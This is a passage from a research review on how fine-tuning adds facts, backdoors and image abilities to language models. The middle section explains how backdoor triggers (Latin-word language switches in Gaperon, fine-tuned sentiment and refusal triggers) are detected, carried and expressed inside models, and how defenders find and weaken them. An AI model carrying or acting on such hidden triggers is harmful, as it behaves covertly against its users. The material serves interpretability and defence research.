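A layer can store many more facts than there are numbers in each key if the keys can overlap slightly. If every key had to be at right angles to all the others, a layer whose keys have 4,000 numbers could store at most 4,000 facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a counting argument. Choosing one of V possible answers takes log₂ V bits, so F facts take F × log₂ V bits, and each weight holds a limited number of bits. With 50,000 possible answers, a million facts need about 15.6 million bits, or about two million weights if each weight holds eight usable bits.

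Garcia and colleagues constructed MLP layers whose capacity grows at the best rate this argument allows, with the number of facts almost proportional to the number of weights. Their proof uses the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. If keys and values point in random directions, the smallest margin is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where m is the length of the key, d the length of the residual stream vector, and C a constant. The 1 is the contribution of the fact itself, and the rest is interference from the other facts. Doubling the number of facts raises the interference by a little over 40%, and doubling the size of the layer roughly cancels this.

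A layer stores a fact as soon as the margin is above zero, but a model may need a larger margin to use the fact. Garcia and colleagues inserted such layers into a small transformer whose attention they had already trained and frozen. The transformer had to find one key in a sequence of irrelevant tokens and return its value. It did so reliably only when the margin was well above zero, because attention gives the MLP layer a slightly distorted version of the key.

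The formula gives a rate of growth, not the number of facts a particular language model can hold. But lack of room is unlikely to be the main problem when a model with billions of weights learns a few thousand facts, even though pretraining has already used much of the space.

### Which tokens and components supply the new fact

In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) used the token-by-token weight grafting described earlier to find where a fine-tuned model retrieves a new fact. They fine-tuned three base models (GPT-2-XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B) and one instruction-tuned model (Gemma-1.1-2B).

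The facts came from three sets of 1,000 film records, one of invented films with real actors, one of invented films with invented actors, and one of real films with shuffled casts. Templates turned each record into five short article-style texts and five question-style or single-sentence ones, giving nearly 10,000 examples per set.

The main test prompt has the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and the correct answer is the co-star from the training data. The model is scored as correct if the first token of the co-star's name is among its five most probable next tokens. Nief and colleagues chose this lenient measure because the models sometimes gave a higher probability to a film title or a word like "the".

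They then ran the pretrained model on the prompt but used the fine-tuned weights in all layers at chosen tokens. The table shows the results for invented films with real actors.

| Tokens processed with fine-tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| The actor's name and the last token | Close to the fully fine-tuned model in all four models |
| The last token only | 53% in Gemma, against 100% when fully fine-tuned; much weaker in GPT-2-XL and Pythia |
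| The actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2-XL |
| Every token except the actor's name and the last | Near zero, like the pretrained model |

The models therefore have two routes to the answer. When a model uses fine-tuned weights only at the name, those weights add information about the co-star to the vector for "Brad Pitt", and the pretrained weights at the last token extract it. When it uses fine-tuned weights only at the last token, the name's vector contains nothing from the film data, so the fine-tuned weights have to supply the co-star. Nief and colleagues call the first route enrichment and the second recall.

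The 28% for GPT-2-XL is direct evidence that pretrained retrieval mechanisms can recall the new facts, because the weights that extract the answer were never trained on the films. In most cases, though, the pretrained weights at the last token were not enough. Each route alone was weaker when Nief and colleagues used a stricter measure than the top five, or when they lowered the learning rate and mixed ordinary text into the training data. The pattern was similar in the other two sets, including the one in which training had to overwrite real casts.

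To see which components recall the new facts, they used the reversal curse. A model trained on "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" usually cannot complete "Nicolas Cage starred in a movie with". They trained one model on such pairs in a single order and another on both orders, then moved parts of the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network and the attention output matrix, which writes the heads' output to the residual stream, together recovered most of the missing ability. Leaving out the output matrix lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

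Another experiment separated the skill of answering such questions from the facts. It combined three models: a pretrained one, a "task" model fine-tuned on the same kind of sentences about other people, and a "relation" model fine-tuned on the tested facts. At the last token, in the upper half of the network, the researchers used the task model's attention with the relation model's MLP layers and output matrix. They also used the task model's attention at the actor's name. The combination reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama.

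The weights that determine where the model attends can thus come from a model that was never trained on the facts, while the late MLP layers and the output matrix supply what is specific to each fact. However, the task model's attention had also been fine-tuned, on sentences of the same form. The experiment shows that the retrieval mechanism works across facts, but not that all of it was learned in pretraining.

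### How the circuit for recalling facts forms

While Nief and colleagues compared models before and after training, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, followed the circuits through continual pretraining. They trained GPT-2-small, GPT-2-medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on short texts about fictional people, each with a birth date, city, field of study, university and company. Each person appeared between 1 and 27 times.

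At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit for recalling these facts. They kept between 8,000 and 50,000 edges, depending on the model, so that the circuit reached more than 70% of the whole model's performance.

Some of the new facts were about subjects the model already knew something about, and the rest were about completely new subjects. Throughout training, both the circuits and the whole models did better on facts about familiar subjects. They also did better on frequent facts than on rare ones. When Ou and colleagues tested circuits on facts of a different frequency, the results suggested that models fail on rare facts because they represent them poorly, not because the circuit cannot handle them. This fits Nief's finding that the same retrieval machinery works for many facts.

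To follow the wiring, they measured how evenly importance is spread over the edges:

H = −Σₑ P(e) log P(e)

H is the entropy of P(e), each edge's share of the total importance score. Four equally important edges give H = 1.39. If one edge has 97% of the importance and the other three have 1% each, H falls to 0.17. In all four models H fell during training, quickly at first and then much more slowly. The slowdown came after seven passes through the data in GPT-2-small, four in GPT-2-medium and one in the other two models. Ou and colleagues call the period before the slowdown "formation", when the circuit's edges change, and the period after it "optimisation", when the edges are mostly settled and the computation improves.

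They tested this division in GPT-2-small with four fixed sets of edges, taken from the start of training, just before and just after the turning point, and the end. They ran each set with the weights from every checkpoint. No set improved during formation, but all four improved during optimisation. The two later sets ended up 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. So the edges that the starting model relied on became more useful as the weights changed, but the edges that joined during formation also added a good deal.

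Deeper layers changed before shallower ones. During formation, the middle and later layers gained edges and the lower layers lost them. The circuit started with almost no mover heads, a type of attention head that helps recall facts, and gained them mainly in the middle and later layers. Ou and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to extract an attribute from a subject, and that the lower layers then add more information to the subject's vector.

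Their evidence for the enrichment is less direct. Performance kept rising after the wiring had stopped changing, and the right answer became visible in the middle and later layers. This fits both an existing account of how pretrained models recall facts and Nief's results, in which GPT-2-XL had the strongest enrichment route of the four models.

The new mover heads are weaker evidence that training built new retrieval mechanisms. A head that already extracted other facts might join the circuit only after the model has stored the new ones. Checking whether the same heads appear in circuits for facts that the base model already recalls would show whether training built these heads or reused them. The early circuits are also as hard to interpret as Wang's circuits for failed arithmetic, because they come from models that cannot yet answer.

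### Facts that a model stores but does not use

A model that can repeat a fact may still fail to use it, even if it learned the fact in pretraining. *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) tested four model families, including BERT and GPT-Neo, on a simple task that depended only on facts they had predicted correctly. All four still fell well short of solving it.

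Fine-tuning on ordinary documents is an especially poor way to add usable facts. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training data ended. The model then correctly answered 11% of the questions about them. They also fine-tuned it to write in a given tone, and another model identified that tone 96% of the time.

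In nearly 4,000 further runs, Zhao and colleagues found that question-and-answer examples taught models new facts much better than articles did, and that numbers were harder to learn than categories. Models also used the new facts poorly in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar problems and even when they could state the facts directly.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) called this the Knowing–Using Gap in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* and looked for its cause inside the models. They took facts from a biomedical database and an academic database that six Qwen and Llama models mostly did not know. Before fine-tuning, the models answered at most about 6% of the questions correctly.

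In one example, the model learns that IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then has to combine the two facts to answer a test question about which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. The table gives results in per cent for the biomedical facts in four of the models. The last column shows accuracy after an intervention called self-patching.

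| Model | Recalls the single facts | Chains two facts | Chains two facts with self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 |

Self-patching copies the vector at the first entity (here "embryo") from one layer of the fine-tuned model into another layer of the same model, on the same question. This leaves the weights unchanged and adds no outside information, so any gain must come from information that was already in the model but at the wrong layer.

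The most effective copies went from early or late layers into the middle ones. Dai and colleagues infer that multi-step reasoning takes place in the middle layers and that new facts often fail to reach them in a usable form. It is surprising that copying from early layers helps, because their output reaches the middle layers anyway. The layers in between must be changing the information in a way that makes it less useful.

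Dai and colleagues also followed two facts through training. Soon after the model had memorised a fact, copying between certain layers began to give the right answer, and the range of layers that worked grew as training continued. For one fact, the range grew until the model needed no copying, but for the other it stopped growing before that point. They attribute this to the training loss, which almost disappears once the model answers the single-fact questions correctly, so training no longer extends the range.

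The size of the recoverable gap is uncertain for two reasons. Dai and colleagues present the patched scores as an upper bound because they use the layers that work best. Some questions also have many true answers, since thousands of genes are active in an embryo, and a model that draws on its pretraining may name a gene other than the expected one. The effect of patching is not purely generic, however, because in a control, copying in a vector from an unrelated fact raised the three Qwen models' scores only to between 15% and 19%.

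Asking the models to reason in writing also helped, and more so in larger models. It raised Qwen-2.5-7B from 12% to 39%, compared with 50% for patching. Written steps let a model recall the two facts one at a time, so the improvement is further evidence that the facts are available and that the difficulty is combining them within a single answer.

Dai and colleagues turned the diagnosis into a training method, which adds a second term to the usual loss:

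L = L_usual + λ · average of ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_mid and h_late are the entity's vectors halfway and three quarters of the way up the network, and the average is over the entity's tokens. Training holds h_late fixed and pulls h_mid towards it, which continues to move information into the middle layers after the usual loss has vanished. With λ = 1, chaining accuracy nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, while the models recalled single facts as well as before. None of the training questions required chaining, so the improvement seems to come from storing the fact where the model's existing mechanisms can use it.

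A model can also store a fact only partially. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models, two sizes from each of four families. The models learned to confirm a correct answer before they could produce it. Gekhman and colleagues had similarly found correct answers inside models that never generated them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

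Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on a changed version of each fact. The models stopped giving the old answer to open questions, but when asked directly about each answer, they confirmed both the old one and the new one. The key–value picture may explain this. A question that contains the old answer probably produces a different key from an open question, and updating one key does not affect a sufficiently different one. The experiment measured only the models' answers, so this explanation remains a guess.

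### New content, mostly old retrieval

A stored fact is a new mechanism only in a narrow sense. Fine-tuning adds an association that causal tests cannot find in the base model, but the model stores it in the same way as facts from pretraining, so it does not need a new circuit for each fact.

Garcia and colleagues showed most clearly that new facts can work with completely unchanged attention, at least in a network built to look up facts. They changed facts in a small transformer by replacing only its MLP layer, as a whole. The model then produced the new facts almost perfectly without disturbing the others, whereas the best earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when changing a tenth of the facts.

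In pretrained language models, the division is less clean. Fine-tuning changes attention as well as the MLP layers, and Ou's circuits gained edges that helped. Nief's hybrid experiment could settle more of this if it used the pretrained model's attention instead of the task model's. If accuracy held up on prompts worded like ordinary text, the retrieval machinery would predate fine-tuning. If accuracy dropped sharply, fine-tuning must have adapted the attention to the new kind of question, though that adaptation would serve every fact of the same kind.

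## Backdoors: what the trigger adds and what it borrows

A backdoor is a trained link between a rare trigger, usually a word or phrase, and a behaviour. The model shows the behaviour only when the trigger is present and otherwise works as usual. Like an invented fact, the link must come from training, because ordinary text does not connect an arbitrary phrase with, say, a switch to French.

The link between trigger and behaviour is only part of what a backdoored model needs. The model also has to detect the trigger, carry a signal from there to the token where it writes its answer, and produce the behaviour. Pretraining may have supplied any of these. For example, a model that already writes good French needs only a cue to start.

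### Language switching in the Gaperon models

The most detailed studies use Gaperon, a family of English–French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers gave the models two harmless triggers, each made of three Latin words. One makes a model continue an English text in French, the other in German.

The developers planted the Gaperon triggers during pretraining, so there is no earlier model without them to compare with. The results therefore apply to fine-tuning only by analogy.

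Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that respond to the trigger. They ran the models on 1,000 English passages, once with the real trigger and once with a fake one, made of other Latin words with the same number of tokens. Then they took one head's average output from the real-trigger runs, copied it into the fake-trigger run, and measured

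Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, patched head) − log p(y | fake trigger)

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. If patching a head raises the probability of y from 1% to 2%, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69. To find the heads that normally set the output language, they repeated the test without any trigger, comparing passages in French, German, Italian or Spanish with English ones.

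They kept the ten highest-scoring heads from each test and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both. Across the three model sizes, the overlap between trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. In the 8B model, they shared five for French and six for German. Two random lists would seldom share any.

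Both tests give high scores to heads that make the same French or German token more probable, whatever activates those heads, so some overlap follows from the design. The result is therefore evidence about how the model produces the output, but much less about how it detects the trigger.

Two further results support the idea that the shared heads do the same job with the trigger as with ordinary text. The top shared head wrote similar vectors after the trigger and after ordinary text in that language. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. Across languages it was closer to zero. Switching off the shared heads also made German text much less predictable to the models, with or without the trigger, but made almost no difference for French in the 8B and 24B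 models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that extensive training on French gave these models other mechanisms for processing it.

A study of Gaperon concludes that its triggers co-opt existing language heads. But Gaperon learned the triggers and its languages in the same training run, so the study cannot show whether the heads formed before the triggers were learned. The best evidence that the heads did not develop for the triggers is that Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, rely on many of the same heads.

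### The path of the French trigger

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8B model, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. They replaced the trigger with noise, restored one internal vector at a time, and measured how much of the French answer came back:

recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupt) / (D_clean − D_corrupt) × 100%

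D is the average score of a set of typical French tokens minus the average for a set of typical English tokens. D was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so restoring a vector that raises D to 2.3 counts as 50% recovery.

Between layers 3 and 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last token. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for only 20–25%. Shuffling all nine tokens nearly always prevents the switch. Reordering the three words while keeping each one intact has much less effect. Four of the five new orders still worked about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the original order, though the complete reversal worked only 70% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads assemble each word separately and then add the results, which would give the same sum in any word order.

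Most of the layers after that seem only to pass the signal on. Probes trained to tell French text from English classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the end. Yet corrupting the last token's vector at any single layer stopped the switch. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's ordinary French direction, but they also found that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so there is no stable direction there to compare the signal with.

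The probes' failure is also less surprising given that they were trained on French and English sentences, and a triggered prompt is still English text with three Latin words at the end. A probe that detects the language of the text so far would correctly classify it as English. A fairer comparison would be with an English prompt that asks for a French answer.

The last token's importance needs a similar qualification. Its vector must matter in the late layers, since the prediction comes from it. The result is more informative for the earlier layers, because later heads could have read the signal from the other eight tokens and evidently did not.

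In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French words, and restoring only its output recovers about 62% of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that this layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike, which fits the shared heads that Lasnier found. But several of those heads are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no component that clearly added to the signal. The studies used different measures and different substitutes for the trigger, which may explain the mismatch.

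The noise made the model write gibberish in six of ten test cases. To check whether it had distorted their results, Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. The results for layers 7, 15 and 31 changed by only about three points, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. The general path therefore seems reliable, though the layer where the gathering begins is less certain.

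### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, divided the signal into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates an internal vector x as

x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

where each direction dⱼ, called a feature, comes from a long learned list, and only a few of the strengths hⱼ are above zero for any one vector. Researchers can remove a feature by setting its strength to zero, or add its direction on a prompt without the trigger.

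Triggered prompts were compared with ordinary pretraining text and with plain requests for a translation. The translation requests matter because a feature that also responds to them may simply represent "answer in French".

Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but most of those in the outputs of attention and MLP layers did not control the switch in language. One attention feature in layer 15 of the 8B model separated triggered prompts from the others without error, yet adding it produced French answers to only 1% of ordinary prompts. Features of the residual stream in the same layer had far more effect. In the best French run, removing the selected features cut the rate of French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them produced French answers to 89% of ordinary prompts. For German, removal cut the rate from 92% to zero, but adding a feature almost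 never produced German. These are the best results from a large search over settings, not typical ones.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text with every trigger removed. One of these contained a feature that switched the model to German on 93% of ordinary prompts, and a French feature reached 91%. The model therefore has strong directions for switching to either language that an autoencoder can find without being trained on triggers. This casts doubt on their suggestion that German is harder to induce because it made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data. It is unknown whether the trigger uses these directions, because replacing the model's vectors with these autoencoders' approximations alone stopped the trigger from working most of the time.

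The features that respond to the trigger are the best candidates for something fine-tuning added, but a model without a backdoor might also represent three unusual Latin words distinctively. In the 8B model, the two triggers shared some detecting features in 13 of the 27 layers that allowed a comparison, while in the 1B model they shared none. In the last layer, the selected features mostly reflected a language choice the model had already made, and removing them did not lower the rate of French answers.

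### Backdoors installed by fine-tuning

Kulumba and colleagues warn that backdoors from fine-tuning may work differently. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023), an early study of such backdoors, located them mainly in MLP layers. The study's smallest models had three layers and were trained on lists of words, from which they learned that positive words usually follow other positive words. Fine-tuning then taught each model that negative words follow one particular positive word.

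After fine-tuning, the trigger word's vectors formed a separate cluster in the first layer, unlike in a model without the backdoor. When Lamparth and Reuel replaced the output of any one of the three MLP layers with its average, the trigger no longer produced negative words. Replacing the second layer's attention output did not weaken the effect. Replacing the first layer's attention output made the model's text incoherent, so that test gives little information about the backdoor.

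They also froze the MLP layers during fine-tuning. The model still learned a backdoor, but training took 50% longer and the effect was 60% weaker. The MLP layers are therefore the easiest place to store the link, but not the only one. This fits the key–value account of MLP layers. In GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), the early MLP layers and the token embeddings again mattered most. They could remove or insert the backdoor by replacing early MLP layers with a much simpler matrix.

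Later work concentrated on attention. BERT is an older model that reads a whole text at once and is often fine-tuned to classify it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in BERT models backdoored for sentiment classification, a small set of heads attends strongly to the trigger's tokens. This rarely happens in clean models, or in backdoored ones when the trigger is absent, so fine-tuning changed what these heads attend to.

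With longer triggers, attention is less concentrated on any one token. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, found a sign of backdoors that does not depend on such concentration. They compared the attention patterns of all pairs of heads in three backdoored versions of Llama-2. The cutoff for the most similar 1% of pairs was already a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.93 on ordinary inputs, and it rose to between 0.97 and 0.995 on triggered ones. Jin and colleagues' explanation is that many heads attend to the trigger because it is such an easy clue to the answer.

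In one backdoored Llama-2-7B model for sentiment classification, training the suspicious attention heads to attend more like the unaffected ones cut the trigger's success rate from 89% to 23%, but accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell, from 87% to 80%. Further training on clean examples recovered most of the lost accuracy. The drop in accuracy suggests that the backdoor used heads that the ordinary task also needed, although retraining heads changes more than their response to the trigger.

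Fine-tuned models that take images as well as text show a related change. In *TCAP*, Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) measured how each head divides its attention between the system instructions, the image and the user's question. On triggered inputs, a few heads in the deeper layers shifted their attention sharply. Some attended more to the part with the trigger and less to the instructions, and others did the opposite. A defender can therefore find poisoned training examples by looking for heads whose attention to the instructions, which are the same in every example, separates the examples into groups. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning repurposes these heads.

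Direct ablation gives stronger evidence that attention carries the signal. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) made one attention head at a time in a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attend equally to all earlier tokens. In layer 18, the most sensitive layer, this cut the trigger's success rate by 39.8% to 43.2%, whichever head they changed. If one or two heads carried the signal, the others should have mattered much less, so the intervention may have disturbed the layer as a whole.

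Lin and colleagues then trained two further triggers into the same model. The most sensitive layer for the original trigger moved from layer 18 to layer 4, which was also the most sensitive layer for the new triggers. Disabling a single head in layer 4 now cut the original trigger's success rate by 94% on average. The original trigger also tended to produce the new triggers' response. Its path through the model therefore depends on what the model learned afterwards, not on the base model alone.

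In the last layer, the vectors for old and new triggers were close to each other and separate from those for ordinary inputs. This is to be expected when the triggers lead to the same fixed phrase, because the last layer's vector largely determines the next token.

### How the two kinds of backdoor compare

Detection happens early both in Gaperon and in Lamparth and Reuel's models, but in different components. The length of the trigger may explain the difference. An MLP layer can recognise a single word from the vector at that word's token, but attention heads must first bring together the parts of a nine-token trigger.

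The signal also seems to travel differently, though part of this difference comes from the test prompts. Kulumba's prompts end with the trigger, so the signal is already at the token from which the model predicts its answer. When a trigger comes earlier, attention heads have to bring the signal forward. Jin and colleagues studied this step by measuring attention from the generated tokens back to the prompt.

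Fine-tuned backdoors usually call for outputs the original model could already produce, such as the other sentiment label, a refusal or abusive text. They therefore probably reuse the model's existing mechanisms for those outputs, as the Gaperon triggers do. But the attention changes described above mostly concern how a model responds to the trigger, and they do not show whether it then uses the same attention heads as for an ordinary refusal or negative label.

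Lasnier's test could settle this on a model that learned its trigger in fine-tuning. Researchers would first use patching to find the heads that set the output language in a clean model. They would then fine-tune the model to switch languages on a harmless trigger, repeat the patching, and restore the original weights of those heads. If the trigger still worked, fine-tuning would have built only the detector and its connection to the language heads. If the trigger stopped working, fine-tuning must also have changed the language heads.

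## Teaching a language model to use images

To answer questions about images, a language model trained only on text needs a new component that turns images into vectors it can use. It is less clear whether the language model itself also needs new mechanisms or can process images with those it developed for text.

### From a picture to a sequence of vectors

Most vision-language models have three parts. The image encoder, a separately trained neural network, divides a picture into small patches and produces a vector for each. Several of the models below use CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. The connector, which may be a single matrix or a network of a few layers, converts each patch vector into one of the size that the language model uses. The language model then processes these vectors together with the tokens of the question. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in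 *LatentLens*, write this as

pᵢ = proj(vᵢ)

x = [p₁, …, p_N, e₁, …, e_T]

where vᵢ is the encoder's vector for patch i, proj is the connector, and the e vectors are the embeddings of the question's T tokens. If a picture has 256 patch vectors and the question has 10 tokens, the language model processes a sequence of 266 vectors. The same attention heads and MLP layers process all of them.

Training usually has two stages. The first trains only the connector to make correct captions more probable, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. The second, visual instruction tuning, trains the connector, the language model and sometimes the encoder on questions and answers about pictures. Any new mechanism inside the language model would normally have to form in the second stage.

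### What an unchanged language model can do with pictures

Researchers can test how much the connector achieves alone by keeping the language model frozen throughout training. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP to an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters by training a single matrix between them, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 instruction examples.

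On yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture, this frozen model was right 72.6% of the time. LLaVA-v1-7B, an early vision-language model with a fine-tuned language model, scored 69.2%, and its successor LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87%. On GQA, a set of harder questions about photographs, the frozen model scored 39.6% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 62%. A text-only model can therefore use pictures fairly well without any change to its weights. Fine-tuning the language model may explain much of LLaVA-1.5's lead, but LLaVA-1.5 also has a much larger language model.

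Krojer and colleagues studied what the patch vectors represent in a frozen language model. They ran about three million picture captions through the model and stored the vector for every token at eight layers. For each patch vector, they found the most similar stored vectors. For a patch showing a building, one close match was "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. GPT-5 judged such matches meaningful for 68% of patch vectors, averaged over 15 vision-language models and all layers. Older methods, which compare a patch vector only with the vectors for single words or word pieces, gave 24% and 32%.

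The patch vectors enter at the bottom of the network, but they most resemble text vectors from layers 8 to 16. The connector therefore seems to produce vectors like those the language model normally computes several layers up. This may explain part of a disagreement about the layer at which image vectors start to resemble text vectors. Venhoff and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare patch vectors at each layer with text features from the same layer, and found a good match only from about layer 18 of 26. A vector that resembles text from layer 10 would fit the features of layer 2 badly. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the late match does not occur in all language models.

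Some skills that seem visual depend on the text the language model was trained on. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) concludes that reasoning ability learned in text pretraining, especially from code, mathematics and academic writing, carries over to images. Perception depends more on the vision encoder and the visual instruction tuning data.

*Back to the Barn with LLAMAs* (Horawalavithana, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) changed only the generation of Llama model, keeping the encoder and training data the same. All three generations described geological images about equally well. When asked for latitude and longitude, the Llama 1 and Llama 2 versions wrote the names of cities and states instead and scored zero, while the Llama 3 version scored 76.5%. The score falls linearly from 100% for an exact answer to zero at an error of 5,000 km, so 76.5% means an average error of at least 1,175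 km. Much of the difference may therefore come from whether the language model can write coordinates at all, rather than from what it gets from the picture.

Fine-tuning on images also preserves some of the language model's ways of representing a task. A task vector is an internal vector that makes a model perform a task when researchers copy it into the model's processing of another prompt. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) found in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* that task vectors from a base language model still work in its fine-tuned vision-language version.

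### What instruction tuning does in the middle layers

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile et al., 2026) examines several vision-language models to find which layers of the language model matter most for images. One test skips layers for the image only, by copying the patch vectors from one layer directly to a later one and stopping the text tokens from attending to them in the layers between.

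Skipping the first six layers for image patches preserved more than 90% of the benefit of having the picture, but skipping about half the network eliminated it. The five-layer blocks that were most damaging to skip were around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. For text tokens, skipping even a few early layers nearly destroyed performance on language tasks. Early layers assemble word pieces into words and phrases, and patch vectors that already resemble text from the middle layers would not need this step.

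A second test blocks attention from text tokens to the image but leaves the processing of the patch vectors intact. In OneVision, blocking this attention in layers 6 to 12 did not hurt performance, but skipping the processing of the patch vectors in those layers did. The model therefore does some processing of the image information before moving it to the question's tokens.

The researchers then examined the vector at the last token of the prompt. For pictures of things such as dogs and cats, they checked whether the prompts with the most similar vectors showed the same class. They varied which answer letter stood for which class across prompts, so that shared letters could not produce the grouping. In the middle layers, up to about 90% of a prompt's nearest neighbours belonged to its class. In later layers, the prompts were grouped by answer letter instead.

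To see what tuning changed, they compared each question about a picture with the same question about a written caption. Their measure is information imbalance:

Δ = (2/N²) Σᵢ rᵢ

For each of N picture prompts, the researchers find the most similar other picture prompt. They then rank the other caption prompts by similarity to the first picture's caption prompt, and rᵢ is the rank of the second picture's caption prompt. With 1,000 prompts, Δ is 0.002 if the nearest neighbour is always the same for pictures and captions, and about 1 if the two are unrelated. Tuning sharply lowered Δ in the middle layers, so pictures and captions with the same content came to be arranged similarly there.

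Finally, they tested whether tuning only these layers is enough. They repeated the second training stage but trained only the middle layers of the language model, together with the connector and, in OneVision, the encoder. For comparison, they trained only the remaining layers. The table gives scores as a percentage of the fully tuned model's.

| Type of task | LLaVA, layers 6–16 | LLaVA, other layers | OneVision, layers 8–25 | OneVision, other layers |
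|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Matching pictures to exact wording | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Captions | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |

In LLaVA, tuning only the middle group, about a third of the layers, worked better than tuning the other two thirds. The advantage was larger on tests where models do much worse without the picture. Earlier work found that tuning the middle layers is also enough to transfer skills between languages.

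The other layers still reached 94% and 98%, so tuning the middle layers is enough to get most of the score but isn't required. *Activating Distributed Visual Region within LLMs for Efficient and Effective Vision-Language Training* (2024) reports that tuning a quarter of the layers, spread evenly through the network, keeps nearly 99% of visual performance. That selection includes some middle layers, which may reconcile the results. The percentages also don't measure how much the language model had to change, because a frozen language model with a trained connector already scores well above zero.

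### Features for "above" and "left of"

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, used stage-wise model diffing to look for changes to individual features in LLaVA-MORE, which combines CLIP with Llama-3.1-8B. They started with existing sparse autoencoders for the original Llama, which have more than a million features across all layers, and continued training them on LLaVA-MORE's internal vectors for 50,000 questions about pictures. Each feature keeps its number during this training, so they could compare its direction before and after.

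The autoencoders adapted very well to the text tokens, leaving 0.5% of the variation unexplained on average, but less well to the patch vectors, where they left 3.7%. Because the features for patch vectors also changed direction heavily in early layers, Naghashyar and colleagues used only the text-token version for the comparison. They selected features that met two conditions:

- The cosine similarity between the feature's old and new directions is among the lowest 25%.
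- The feature's average squared strength on prompts with pictures (its "visual energy") is above a small threshold.

About 5% of all features met both criteria, mostly in the middle layers. Naghashyar and colleagues describe them as "vision-preferring" features that emerge or reorient during fine-tuning, but they do not report how many emerged and how many reoriented. Every feature started from one in the original dictionary, so even a feature for something entirely new would look like an old one that had changed direction.

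The 5% is not a count of new features, because some features would fall in the lowest 25% of similarities even if tuning had changed very little. Visual energy, measured at text tokens, shows that a feature is active when there is a picture, but not that it is less active without one. Further training on new text can also rotate an autoencoder's features when the language model has not changed. Continuing the same training on the original Llama's activations for the same questions would show how much of the rotation came from that.

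The next step gives stronger evidence about what some of these features do. The researchers picked out features that were active more often on questions with words such as "left" or "behind", and kept those that stayed active when a neutral request to describe the objects' positions replaced the question. They then removed one feature at a time at the text tokens:

y ← y − (yᵀv)v

Here y is the model's internal vector and v is the unit vector in the feature's direction. For y = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the six features with the largest effects.

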